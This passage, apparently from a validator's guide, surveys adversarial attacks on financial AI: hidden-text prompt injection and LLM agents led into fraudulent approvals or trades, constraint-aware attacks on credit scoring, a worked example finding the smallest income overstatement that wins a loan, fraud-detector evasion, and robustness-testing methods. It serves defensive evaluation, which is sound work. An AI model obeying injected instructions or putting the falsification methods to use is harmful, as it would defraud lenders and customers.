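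When hidden text contains an instruction, the attack becomes an indirect prompt injection. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) explains that the attacker only has to put the instruction in a version of the document that the software processes but the user does not inspect. It also describes a detector, PhantomLint, that looks for differences between that version and the one the user sees.

Success rates vary with the model and with how testers count successes. In *INFUSE* (2026), a language model judge classified 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised, compared with 15.4% for a rule-based check. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt counted as a success only if the model took a harmful action and the attack met conditions on concealment. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts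 succeeded, depending on the model.

Even the lowest of those rates may be too high for an agent that can make payments. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, someone who sent 200 documents would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Unlike the participants, however, a fraudster who emails invoices to a bank cannot see the whole conversation.

### Agents that approve and trade

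*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI agents in financial roles behave under attack. It used 31 simulated workplaces, including lending, insurance and payments, in which an agent could change database records. An attack counted as successful if the agent took a prohibited action, such as a fraudulent approval. Across 856 attacks, the average success rate for the ten models tested ranged from 6.7% to 50.0%. In lending, it ranged from 2.7% to 41.3%.

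Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average attack success rate, at 6.7% compared with 7.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But at least one of the eight attack techniques worked on 26% of the weaknesses tested in Haiku, compared with 21% in Sonnet. The second comparison matters more when an attacker can try every technique. The attacks were prompts that openly pressed or tricked the agent, so a person reading the log could have spotted many of them. The results show what an agent may do once a malicious instruction reaches it, but not whether the instruction could arrive unnoticed.

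In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested a trading agent on 15 US stocks over about 10,000 decisions. Instructions inserted into its news feed changed 14% of its decisions, while fabricated news changed 62%. A successful attack led the agent to commit about $16,000 of its $20,000 in the direction the attacker wanted. Most of the tests used GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, but GPT-5 resisted false factual claims no better than the larger GPT-4o, which failed 93% of the time.

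Fabricated news does not fit the definition of an adversarial example very well, because a human trader who believed the story might have made the same trade. The remedy is to check the source. But Wang and Saxena also removed superficial signs of credibility from a false claim without changing the claim itself, and one item's success rate fell from 100% to 0%. An agent that makes a different trade when only the presentation changes has the weakness that adversarial tests are meant to find.

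### When software can judge and when people have to

Software can check whether an input looks normal when there are two versions to compare and a clear rule for what should match, but it cannot determine whether a stamp looks suspicious or a sentence has become less optimistic.

| Input | What software can check | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Cheque or invoice image | Whether every pixel stayed within a tight limit | Whether the amount is unchanged and the marks look ordinary |
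| PDF file | Whether the extracted text matches the visible page | Whether any remaining difference matters |
| Face photograph | Whether the pixel change is very small | Whether a larger change still shows the same person |
| Reworded news | Whether names and figures have survived | Whether the meaning and sentiment are the same |
| Hidden text or look-alike letters | Whether the file contains anything the reader cannot see | Very little |

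If no pixel in an image has changed by more than two levels, a validator can usually assume that nobody will notice. Much larger changes to some pixels may also go unnoticed, so she should not discard an input just because it exceeds a tight pixel limit.

Human judgements can considerably change the result of a test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a validator rewords 1,000 sentences that a model had labelled correctly, and the model's label changes for 300 of them. Two analysts read those 300 rewordings without seeing the model's answers, and agree that 210 still have their original sentiment. The attack success rate is at least 21%, and is 30% only if the other 90 are also valid. The validator should also give the analysts some of the original sentences, because if they disagree with the accepted labels on a tenth of those, they will reject some valid rewordings too.

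## Can a credit application or payment be altered within the rules of the data?

An attacker can alter a loan application so that it still obeys every stated rule of the data but the model changes its decision. In one set of tests on real loan data, such attacks reversed most of the correct refusals for four of the five neural networks. However, the attackers had far more access than an applicant has, and the researchers assumed that the changes did not affect the true answer.

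### Why image methods fail on tables

Gradient methods change every pixel of an image slightly, and the result is still an image. Applied to a loan application, the same step might produce a term of 38.5 months from a lender that offers only 36 or 60. Models often store a category such as housing as columns of zeros and ones, so the step might also produce an applicant who is 80% tenant and 20% homeowner. It would also change fields the applicant doesn't control, such as the interest rate.

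Other fields are tied together. If P is the amount borrowed, r the monthly interest rate and n the number of months, the monthly instalment m has to satisfy

m = P × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ).

An attack that lowers the amount and leaves the instalment alone has described a loan that does not exist. Some rules are inequalities. For records from the US lender Lending Club, Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, give the example

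open accounts ≤ total accounts.

The hypothetical loan below must satisfy both rules. The applicant can choose the amount and term and can close accounts, but she cannot change the interest rate or erase her credit history.

| Field | Original | Flawed alteration | Repaired alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | £10,000 | £9,400 | £9,400 |
| Annual interest rate | 12% | 11.6% | 12% |
| Term (36 or 60 months) | 36 | 38.5 | 36 |
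| Monthly instalment | £332.14 | £325.00 | £312.21 |
| Open accounts | 7 | 5.9 | 6 |
| Total accounts, open and closed | 7 | 5.4 | 7 |
| Housing | Rents | 80% rents, 20% owns | Rents |

Only the amount in the flawed version is acceptable. The repaired version keeps that amount, recalculates the instalment and has the applicant close one account. The tester then has to run the model again, because repair can undo the attack: a model that accepted the flawed record may reject the repaired one.

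The repaired record is feasible, but borrowing £600 less and closing an account might also make the applicant slightly safer, so an approval could be correct. Simonetto and colleagues assume that the true answer stays the same for any change within the perturbation budget.

The rules also allow some odd records. The limits for each field were the lowest and highest values in the training data, which permits combinations that no borrower has ever had.

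### How Constrained Adaptive Attack works

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, built the rules of the data into the search for adversarial examples. Their attack starts with a fast gradient phase, then runs a slower evolutionary search on the records whose classification the gradient phase failed to change.

The gradient phase tries to increase

the model's error − the total penalty for broken rules.

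The penalty for a rule is zero when the record obeys the rule and otherwise grows with the size of the violation. The flawed loan has 5.9 open accounts but only 5.4 accounts in total, so its penalty would be 0.5.

At each of ten steps, the attack moves the record in the direction that most increases this quantity, blended with the direction of its previous step. If the total change exceeds the budget, the attack scales it back. It then repairs the record by recalculating every field that an equation determines, such as the instalment. The steps start large, and the attack halves them when progress stalls. It runs once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget, in case the first run gets stuck among records that break a rule.

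Repairing the record at every step made a difference only on the loan data. One model still caught 30.4% of bad loans after the gradient phase without the repair, compared with 6.3% with it. The repair does not handle inequalities, so the attack relies on the penalty for those.

The evolutionary search needs only the model's score, not its gradient. It keeps a population of 200 altered versions of the record. In each of 100 rounds, it makes 100 new versions by combining and randomly changing existing ones, for a total of about 10,000 queries per loan application. After each round, it keeps the versions that come closest to fooling the model with the smallest changes and the fewest rule violations. At the end, a version counts as a success only if it flips the decision, stays within the budget and obeys every rule.

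### Results on credit scoring

The researchers tested five neural network designs on a dataset of 1.2 million Lending Club loans. They attacked only defaulted loans that the model had correctly flagged. The table gives the share of defaulted loans that each model catches and the attack success rate calculated from those shares.

| Model | No attack | After the gradient phase | After the full attack | Attack success rate |
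|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 27.1% | 7.9% | 89% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 100% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.6% | 2.4% | 96% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 6.3% | 0.4% | 99% |
| STG | 66.4% | 55.5% | 53.6% | 19% |

A lender choosing by ordinary performance would see little difference between these models and would have no reason to pick STG, the only one that withstood the attacks. Even without an attack, all five miss about a third of bad loans, so many bad applicants would be approved without altering their applications.

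Simonetto and colleagues ran the greedy search of Kireev and colleagues on the same loans. The search was much weaker against four of the models (RLN still caught 38.9% of bad loans) and slightly stronger against STG. The comparison slightly disadvantages the search, because the test used a distance budget, while Kireev and colleagues designed the search around prices.

TabTransformer caught 23.8% of bad loans at a budget of 0.25, 7.9% at 0.5 and 2.2% at 1, but 7.1% at 5. The model cannot be safer at 5 than at 1, because every change allowed at a budget of 1 is also allowed at 5. The attack did worse at 5 because it had more possibilities to search in the same number of attempts.

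The details of an attack's code can matter as much as its budget. In the 2023 version of this research, an older gradient attack called CPGD cut the share of bad loans that RLN caught to 1.9%. In the 2024 version, an attack of the same name had no effect on RLN. This may be because the formula in the earlier paper rescales each step to a fixed length, while the one in the later paper does not. A validator who reports only that a model "withstood CPGD" therefore omits important details of the attack.

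### What the attacker has to know and how often they can try

In their 2023 tests, Simonetto and colleagues varied how much the attacker knew. At most, the attacker had the model, its training data and the rules. In other tests, the attacker had no access to the model and built a stand-in from all of the training data, a tenth of it, or separate data of the same kind. Attacks developed on these stand-ins worked against all the ordinary loan models, even when the attacker had none of the lender's own records. A fraudster with a public loan dataset might therefore be able to prepare an attack on a lender that has never published anything.

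Attacks developed on a substitute model failed completely when the attacker did not know the rules of the data, because the altered records contained contradictory values.

This finding is less reassuring for a lender than it sounds, because the lender's own software keeps the record consistent. A real applicant enters the amount and the term in a form, and the software calculates the instalment, so she can submit a valid application without knowing the formula. She may misjudge how the calculated fields will change the score, which would make the attack less accurate.

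The number of queries is a more serious obstacle for an applicant. With 2,500 queries per loan, the evolutionary search reduced TabTransformer's catch rate from 70.6% to 25.8%, and 10,000 queries reduced it to 15.0%. Quadrupling the number of queries again did not lower the rate further on the loan data, but on data about botnets (networks of hijacked computers), the same increase cut RLN's catch rate from 94.0% to 1.0%.

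No applicant gets that many attempts or sees a score. Simonetto and colleagues say their querying attacker sees only the decision, but their search uses the model's probability. These figures therefore apply to an attacker who has obtained a copy of the model or a good substitute.

### TabularBench

In *Tabular Bench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) used the same attack to compare more than 200 models on credit scoring, phishing, botnets, malware and survival in intensive care. They trained each of the five designs normally and on attacked records, with and without extra synthetic data. They ran the attack twice on each model, once enforcing the data's rules and once ignoring them.

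On the loan data, the attack that ignored the rules left the scores of all five normally trained models unchanged. It may have flipped many decisions, but the researchers discarded any altered record that broke a rule and counted the attack on it as a failure. On the unchanged scores, TabTransformer ranked first, RLN second and STG last. When the attack followed the rules, STG ranked first and RLN last. The difference was even more extreme on the botnet data, where one TabNet model caught 96.1% of botnet traffic under the attack that ignored the rules and none under the one that followed them.

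If the researchers had counted the impossible records as successful attacks, they would instead have understated the models' robustness, perhaps enough to make sound models look broken. A validator who reads "robust accuracy: 69.5%" therefore needs to know whether the attack was designed to follow the data's rules and how the test handled records that broke them.

The benchmark measures robustness by attacking only the bad loans, so a model that refuses every applicant gets a perfect score. One version of TabNet did this. It caught 100% of bad loans with and without an attack, and its accuracy across all loans was 20.1%, which is the share of loans that were bad. Simonetto and colleagues left such models out of their main comparisons, but milder cases are harder to spot. Training on attacked records and synthetic data raised the share of bad loans that VIME caught under attack from 2.4% to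 76.8%. Its accuracy across all loans fell from 64.5% to 53.5%, so part of the improvement came from refusing more good borrowers.

No single kind of synthetic data worked best for every model and task. The simplest method, which mixes half the fields of two records with the same outcome, was best in 7 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. Ordinary performance was barely correlated with performance under attack among normally trained loan models (0.15), but the correlation was 0.76 among those trained on attacked records. A bank can't use the higher figure to infer the robustness of a model it trained normally.

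### Boosted trees

Much financial scoring uses boosted trees, which the benchmark did not attack. It did measure the performance of XGBoost, a popular program for building them, without attacks. On the loan data, XGBoost gave a randomly chosen bad loan a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one 72.3% of the time, compared with 70.9% to 72.2% for the neural networks. A lender with an XGBoost model therefore has little reason to switch to a neural network, and it cannot judge directly from the results above how vulnerable its model is.

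A boosted-tree model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each tree asks a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether income exceeds £32,000, and contributes a fixed number of points depending on the answers. The score stays constant between thresholds and jumps when an input crosses one. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so a gradient attack cannot use it to decide how to change the input. This makes trees more awkward to attack but no safer, since an extra £1 of income can cross a threshold.

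The evolutionary search and the greedy search of Kireev and colleagues still work on trees, since both need only scores. The trial changes have to be large enough to cross a threshold. Otherwise the score will stay the same, and a field may wrongly appear to have no effect.

If the attacker sees only the decision, they can start from an application that the lender approved and move it towards their own, checking that it is still approved. Suppose the approved applicant earns £46,000, the attacker earns £30,000 and their applications are otherwise identical. Submitting the midpoint, £38,000, halves the range that could contain the cutoff. Three answers narrow the range to £2,000 and ten narrow it to about £16. Three attempts are therefore enough to find a useful false value for one field, but not to explore combinations of a dozen fields.

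A better option for a validator is to read the thresholds from the bank's model file, which lists all of them. The score can change only when a value crosses a threshold, so she can test a finite list of incomes just above and below each threshold instead of an endless range. An invented example is a model with three trees that approves anyone scoring at least 0.2.

| Tree | Points |
|---|---|
| A | +0.3 if income is over £32,000, otherwise −0.1 |
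| B | −0.2 if time in the job is 24 months or less; above that, +0.4 if income is over £31,500, otherwise 0 |
| C | +0.2 if credit use is below 50%, otherwise −0.1 |

An applicant with an income of £31,000, 23 months in the job and 60% credit use scores −0.4. Claiming an income of £32,001 raises her score to 0, and claiming 25 months alone raises it to −0.2. With both claims she scores 0.6 and gets the loan. The search then changes the outcome of one tree at a time to find a smaller lie. If tree A goes back to "no" while tree B keeps its best outcome, her income has to be between £31,500 and £32,000. At £31,501 she scores 0.2, which is still enough, so she needs to overstate her income by only £501.

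Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020) used this method in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, on models with up to hundreds of trees. It was up to thousands of times faster than an exact search for the smallest change, and found smaller changes than attacks that use only the model's decisions. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) had earlier found, in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, that boosted trees and random forests (which average many trees) were extremely easy to fool on handwritten digits. Neither result gives a success rate for loan applications, where an attacker controls only some fields.

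The rules of the data are fairly easy to add to a tree search. The instalment formula isn't linear, but at a fixed rate the instalment is a constant multiple of the amount for each term. At 12% a year, it is 3.32% of the amount over 36 months and 2.22% over 60. The tester can search each term separately and discard any combination of thresholds that no loan at that rate and term could satisfy.

### Tabular foundation models as targets and as tools

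An attacker without the bank's model file can now use tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN and TabICL, as another source of gradients. These models have already learned from many tables. A user supplies labelled records alongside the new case, and the model predicts the answer without further training. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, 2025) found these models fragile under attack. It also found that altered records made with them fooled random forests and XGBoost, and to a lesser extent neural networks built for tables.

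This weakens the argument that tree models are protected because they have no gradient. An attacker can use the foundation model's gradient to alter a record, then submit that record to the tree model. The attacker still needs labelled records that resemble the bank's, but no longer has to train and tune a substitute model. A validator can use the same method to test a purchased model whose vendor won't disclose its internals.

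Djilani's proposed defence leaves the foundation model unchanged and gradually replaces the records supplied alongside each case with adversarially altered ones. It improved robustness on several datasets. This would be quicker for a bank than retraining, but whoever controls those records would partly control the model's output.

A newer comparison favors foundation models over trees but does not settle which banks should prefer. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that TabPFN scored higher than XGBoost on average across 49 datasets under nine conditions, including one without any attack. The names of the conditions suggest that most involve poisoned training data or rescaled fields, so the results provide little evidence about evasion. TabPFN also led by 0.026 on clean data, and its lead was smaller under several of the attacks. In one condition, the margin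 of error for its lead included zero.

### Attacks on banks' own systems

Public loan data leaves out much of the system around a working model. In *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2020) attacked a major bank's credit-scoring system. Existing attack methods produced many altered applications, but every one broke at least one rule. The researchers then wrote an evolutionary search that tried to satisfy the rules, flip the decision and maximize the overdraft. It produced thousands of valid adversarial examples.

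After the system was retrained on adversarial examples from the attack, the attack failed. This is encouraging, but it is evidence only about the attack the system was trained to resist.

Payments raise a further difficulty because a fraud model uses the customer's history as well as the payment. Its inputs might include the number of payments that day, the total spent and the ratio to the customer's usual spending. A fraudster can change these figures only by making payments, because the bank's software calculates them.

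Suppose a customer usually spends £50 a day and a fraudster wants £600. A single payment would be 12 times the usual daily amount. Four payments of £150 would each be only three times that amount, but making them all on one day would raise the number of payments and leave the daily total at £600. Spreading them over four days would reduce this to one payment and £150 a day, but would give the customer three more days to notice. An attack that lowers the amount in a data table without changing the number of payments does not account for this trade-off, so it will overstate how easily the fraudster can succeed.

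Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020) dealt with such calculated fields, using two datasets from real banks, in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*. They built stand-in models to choose fraudulent transactions that would look legitimate. Between 60% and 100% of the attacks went undetected, depending on the detector. More knowledge helped the attacker little until they knew everything about the system. A bank that keeps half its fraud rules secret may therefore gain less protection than it expects.

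Lunghi and colleagues (2025) argue in *FRAUD-RLA* that earlier attacks on card fraud detection assume the attacker knows too much. Their attacker learns by trial and reward which payments get through, and does not need the training data. They report that the attack works against two detection systems on three datasets. This attack is more realistic for a criminal with a stock of stolen cards than the attacks on loan data are for an applicant, because the criminal can make many attempts and see each result. The bank can also watch for these attempts, since the attacker has to learn by making payments through the bank's own system.

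### What "imperceptible" can mean for a record

A record can follow all the rules of the data and still look strange to a fraud analyst. Simonetto and colleagues point out that this matters where staff check decisions by hand, because the staff could stop an attack that the model misses. Researchers define "imperceptible" in several ways, and a record can meet one definition without meeting the others.

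The most common requirement is that the overall change be small. The loan tests limited the Euclidean distance between the original and altered applications to 0.5. What this limit allows depends on how the tester scales the fields. If housing is recorded in columns of zeros and ones, switching from "rents" to "owns" changes two columns by 1 each, a distance of 1.41. A limit of 0.5 would then rule out any change of category, even though ticking a different box is easy, unless the tester first scaled those columns down.

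Another measure is the number of fields changed. An analyst who compares an application with last year's is more likely to overlook one changed field than ten, even if the one change is large. But some fields attract more attention than others. Ballet and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, therefore give changes to important fields a higher weight, so that their attack tends to change fields that an expert would care less about. In the tests by Simonetto and colleagues, this attack almost never succeeded, because it did not take account of the rules of the data, and a system can reject records that break them.

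An altered record can also stay close to the original in every field and still combine values that rarely occur together. Suppose income and credit limit have a correlation of 0.8. One applicant is a standard deviation above average on both, and another is a standard deviation above average on income and one below on credit limit. Both are 1.41 standard deviations from the average by Euclidean distance. The Mahalanobis distance, which takes the correlation into account, is 1.05 for the first and 3.16 for the second, so the second is about three times as far from the average by this measure. When the data is less regular, testers can instead measure how far the altered record is from the nearest real ones.

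*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) scores five attacks for imperceptibility as well as success, on four models and eleven datasets. Its imperceptibility scores are calculated, so they are still only a guess about what an analyst would notice. When Simonetto and colleagues published their benchmark in 2024, they knew of no study that had checked such measures against human judgement, and they chose Euclidean distance largely because it was well established.

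A bank can test whether its own analysts notice altered records by mixing them with ordinary ones, showing them all in the usual software and asking which need a closer look. If the analysts pick out 30% of the altered records and 25% of the ordinary ones, they can barely tell them apart. If they pick out 80% and 25%, manual review is a useful compensating control, but only for applications that a person reads. Where the system approves loans automatically, nobody sees the record before the money goes out, so an attacker doesn't need to make it look ordinary to an analyst.

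## Does a failed attack show that a model is robust?

A failed attack shows only that one search, with particular settings, found no adversarial example. A better search might find one, so the robust accuracy that a tester measures with an attack is an upper limit on the model's true robust accuracy. Researchers have repeatedly published limits that were far too high. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call robustness a negative goal because the defender has to show that no attack works.

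### No success in 300 cases

Suppose a validator draws 300 applications at random, attacks each one and never changes a decision. If the attack's true success rate on such applications were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

She can therefore be 95% confident that this attack would succeed on no more than about 1% of the applications she sampled from. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer, so the limit is about 3% for 100 cases and 0.1% for 3,000. If the attack had succeeded three times in 300, the limit would be about 2.6%.

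The cases have to be independent. If the validator tests 30 altered versions of each of 10 applications, her 300 results may provide little more information than 10 independent ones, for which the limit is 26%. The limit is also an average over all applicants. If 2% of applicants are self-employed with short credit histories, a sample of 300 applicants contains about six of them, and six failed attacks are compatible with a success rate of up to 39% in that group.

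A larger sample does not make up for a weak attack. A validator might test the thirty-feature scorecard on 300 applicants, each 0.3 points short of the cutoff, by moving every feature 0.012 standard deviations in a random direction. The validator will almost certainly record no successes and an upper limit of 1% on the success rate. That limit is correct for random changes, but someone who uses the weights to choose each direction succeeds with all 300 applicants.

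### Models that hide their gradients

A gradient attack uses the slope of the model's error to choose each change. If the slope is missing or misleading, the attack fails even when adversarial examples are plentiful. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner describe three ways this happens. Rounding and similar steps leave no useful slope. Random changes to each input alter the slope from one run to the next, so a single measurement is unreliable. Long chains of calculations can shrink the slope to almost nothing or make it extremely large.

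A lender can hide gradients by accident. Many scorecards sort income into bands and give every income in a band the same points, so the gradient for income is zero, as it is in tree models. An applicant can still raise their score by claiming enough income to move up a band.

A defence called thermometer encoding did much the same to images. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy on a standard set of small photographs. But when they attacked a different model and tested the resulting images on their own, accuracy fell to 67%. This was a warning sign because an attacker with full access to a model should never do worse than one without it.

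Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked the real model but used a smooth approximation of the encoding to calculate the gradient. Robust accuracy fell to 30%, compared with about 50% for adversarial training without the encoding. The encoding had made the model weaker, because the designers had trained the model against an attack that could not find the worst inputs.

Another defence resized and padded each image at random. Its designers considered it computationally impossible to attack all the random variations at once. The three researchers averaged the gradient over a sample of these variations, which reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero. Of the nine defences they studied from a leading 2018 conference, seven hid their gradients. Their attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other partly.

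A gradient-based attack can also fail because the model is very confident. With two possible answers, the gradient of the usual loss is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. If the correct answer's internal score is 20 higher than the other's, 1 − p is about two billionths, and at larger gaps the computer rounds it to zero. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested one model that had 79.7% accuracy under an attack using this loss, but 44.5% under a similar attack whose loss did not depend on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every internal score by 100 changes none of a model's decisions, but it can make the first attack fail.

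### Attacks designed for the defence

An *adaptive attack* is one that the tester designs for the particular model and defence. By 2020 nearly all new defence papers reported testing with one, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences to cover a range of ideas, and defeated them all. Most of the defences added no robustness.

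Many of the original testers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own defence. The attacks that worked were simpler than those in the original papers and used only known techniques. The difficult part was reading the defence closely enough to see which component mattered. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", so a validator who buys a testing tool and runs it on its default settings has not carried out an adaptive attack.

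In an invented example, a bank puts a filter in front of its credit model to reject unusual-looking applications. The validator alters the applications of 100 declined applicants. This changes the model's decision in 80 cases, but the filter rejects 76 of those applications, so the attack's success rate is 4%. She then designs a second attack that avoids changes that the filter would flag as unusual. It changes only 50 decisions, but the filter rejects just 5 of those applications, so the success rate is 45%, about eleven times that of the first attack.

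### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to work without expert tuning. It runs four attacks on every input and counts the input as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that set their step sizes automatically and use different loss functions. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and uses only the model's scores.

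They ran it on 49 models from published papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for all but one. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. Combining attacks helps even when they seem about equally strong, because they succeed on different inputs. On one model, the two best attacks separately reduced accuracy to 33.6% and 31.2%, and all four together reduced it to 29.4%.

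One of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied, k-winners-take-all, shows how misleading a single attack can be. It keeps only the largest values in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero, so the model's scores jump erratically when the input changes slightly. Its designers reported 52.4% robust accuracy. In Croce and Hein's tests, FAB had full access to the model but found no adversarial examples, so a validator who ran only FAB would have reported that the attack did not reduce the model's 79.3% accuracy. Square Attack, which does not use gradients, cut accuracy to 20.4%, and the full set of attacks cut it to 18.5%.

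Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as a minimum test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack. It is designed for images, so it can change every input freely and would produce many impossible loan applications. The attack by Simonetto and colleagues suits tabular models better because it enforces the rules of the data.

### Whether testing has improved

Researchers now have better tools for comparing defences. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a public leaderboard that lists more than 120 defended models and their accuracy under AutoAttack. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) says such leaderboards made results reliable and comparable, after adaptive attacks had bypassed over 50 published defences.

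*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) finds that many assessments of attacks use mismatched models, unverified code and unequal computing budgets. It introduces AttackBench, a benchmark that ranks individual implementations of gradient attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes robustness as often improperly measured, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) warns that results are particularly sensitive to an attack's settings and code. The loan tests had the same problem. Two versions of an attack called CPGD gave opposite results for one model.

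Testing is weaker for the language models that banks use to read documents and run agents. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports breaking 12 well-known defences and argues that adaptive attacks are used less well in this field than they were in adversarial machine learning a decade ago. Attacking large models is also expensive, so *Adversarial Alignment* predicts that fewer outside researchers will recheck published claims.

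An adaptive attack can be weaker than the ordinary version of the same attack. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) compares adaptive and ordinary versions of three attacks against eight defences of Google's Gemini model. The adaptive version did worse in 8 of the 24 comparisons. A tester should therefore run both versions and count a case as broken if either succeeds.

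Most of the corrections to published results came from outsiders who obtained the model and attacked it again. Few outsiders will be able to do this with a bank's private credit model, so the validator has to look for faults in her own test.

### Checks on the test itself

Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks that can expose a faulty attack.

| Check | Expected result | What a different result suggests |
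|---|---|---|
| Double the number of steps or queries | The success rate stays about the same | The attack stopped too early |
| Increase the perturbation budget | The success rate never falls | The search is getting lost among the extra possibilities |
| Remove the budget | The success rate is close to 100% | The attack has a fault or the model hides its gradients |
| Compare white-box and black-box attacks | The white-box attack does at least as well | The model hides its gradients, or the white-box attack has poor settings |
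| Try 100,000 random changes per input | They find nothing that the attack missed | The attack is overlooking easy cases |
| Attack a model with a known weakness | The attack finds the weakness | The attack does not work |

The number of steps an attack needs varies widely, so a setting that was sufficient for one model may be far too low for another. On standard image tests, white-box attacks generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries. In the tests by Simonetto and colleagues, extra queries made no difference on the loan data but broke a botnet model.

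A validator should not limit the attacker's computation just to keep the test short, since someone with a copy of the model can run it for much longer. But a limit on the number of applications to the live system can be realistic. If the attack's success rate keeps rising with more applications, the model's safety depends on that limit, and the bank has to enforce it.

The unlimited-budget check needs some adjustment for financial data. An applicant who can misstate only her time in the job might be refused even if she claims forty years, so a success rate below 100% could reflect the model rather than a fault in the attack. To check the attack itself, the validator should temporarily let it change every field. The attack should then always succeed, because it can turn any declined application into a copy of an approved one. If it ever fails, either the attack is faulty or the model refuses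 everyone, as one version of TabNet did in the loan benchmark.

Validators need to compare white-box and black-box results case by case as well as on average. Suppose each attack succeeds on 30 of the same 100 applications, but only 10 applications are in both groups. Both attacks have a 30% success rate, yet each missed 20 applications that the other broke, and at least 50% of the applications are vulnerable.

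For the known-weakness check, a validator can run the attack on a small model whose weakness she has worked out by hand, such as the three-tree credit model. If the attack finds no weakness in this model, it is not ready for use on the real one.

These checks can reveal a bad test, but passing them does not show that a test is good. Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item on their list.

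### The case for proof

If an attack can always fail for lack of skill, the only conclusive evidence is a proof that no adversarial example exists within the budget. Carlini and colleagues, several of whom have broken many defences themselves, prefer proofs to attacks where proofs are possible. *Certified accuracy*, the share of inputs on which a model is correct and provably cannot be moved to another answer, gives a lower limit to set against the upper limit from an attack:

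certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

For one model that classifies handwritten digits in Croce and Hein's tests, the proof gave a robust accuracy of 93.32% and the attack gave 93.96%. The true figure lies between them, and only 64 of the 10,000 test images were neither proven robust nor successfully attacked.

For a linear score, the division that gave 0.12 in the three-feature example proves that no smaller change per feature can get the declined applicant the loan.

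### Exact answers for tree models

Tree models take more work to verify, but an exact proof is possible because they split on thresholds. The standard method is mixed-integer programming, which finds the best solution to a set of linear equations and inequalities where some variables must be whole numbers.

In the three-tree model, let a be 1 if the applicant states an income over £32,000 and 0 otherwise. Let b be the same for £31,500, and let c be 1 if she claims more than 24 months in her job. Let w be 1 only if b and c are both 1. She cannot alter her credit use, so her score is

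−0.4 + 0.4a + 0.2c + 0.4w, with a ≤ b, w ≤ b and w ≤ c.

The first inequality encodes the fact that an income over £32,000 is also over £31,500. The solver looks for the smallest overstatement of income that brings the score to the cutoff of 0.2. If her stated income is £31,500 or less, then a, b and w are all 0, and the score cannot exceed −0.2 whatever she claims about her job. This proves that an overstatement of £500 is not enough. The earlier search had already found that £501 works.

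A program could try every combination in such a small model, but each extra threshold can double the number of combinations. A solver therefore begins by letting the yes-or-no variables take fractional values. The best score in this easier problem is at least as high as any real application could get. If that score is below the cutoff, the solver can discard the whole group of combinations at once.

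In the worst case, the time the exact method takes still grows exponentially with the size of the model. In *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) call it impractical for large ensembles and propose an alternative that gives a guaranteed lower limit on the smallest input change that would make an attack succeed. The alternative was hundreds of times faster than the exact method, and they used it on boosted models with hundreds of deep trees.

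*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) explains how the faster method works. Each end point of a tree corresponds to a box of possible inputs, and one application can reach a set of end points only if their boxes overlap. The method checks whether any overlapping set within a given distance could reverse the decision. It repeats this check ten times, shrinking the distance when it cannot rule out a reversal and expanding it when it can. If the true smallest change is 0.12 and the method guarantees 0.08, the guarantee is valid, but the bank does not learn whether changes between 0.08 and 0.12 could reverse the decision.

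A proof that ignores the rules of the data is also valid, because it covers impossible applications as well as possible ones. But ignoring the rules may make the model look weaker than it is, since an attempted proof could fail because of a change that nobody can submit. An attack that ignores the rules can make the model look stronger than it is, as happened in the loan benchmark.

### Randomised smoothing for larger models

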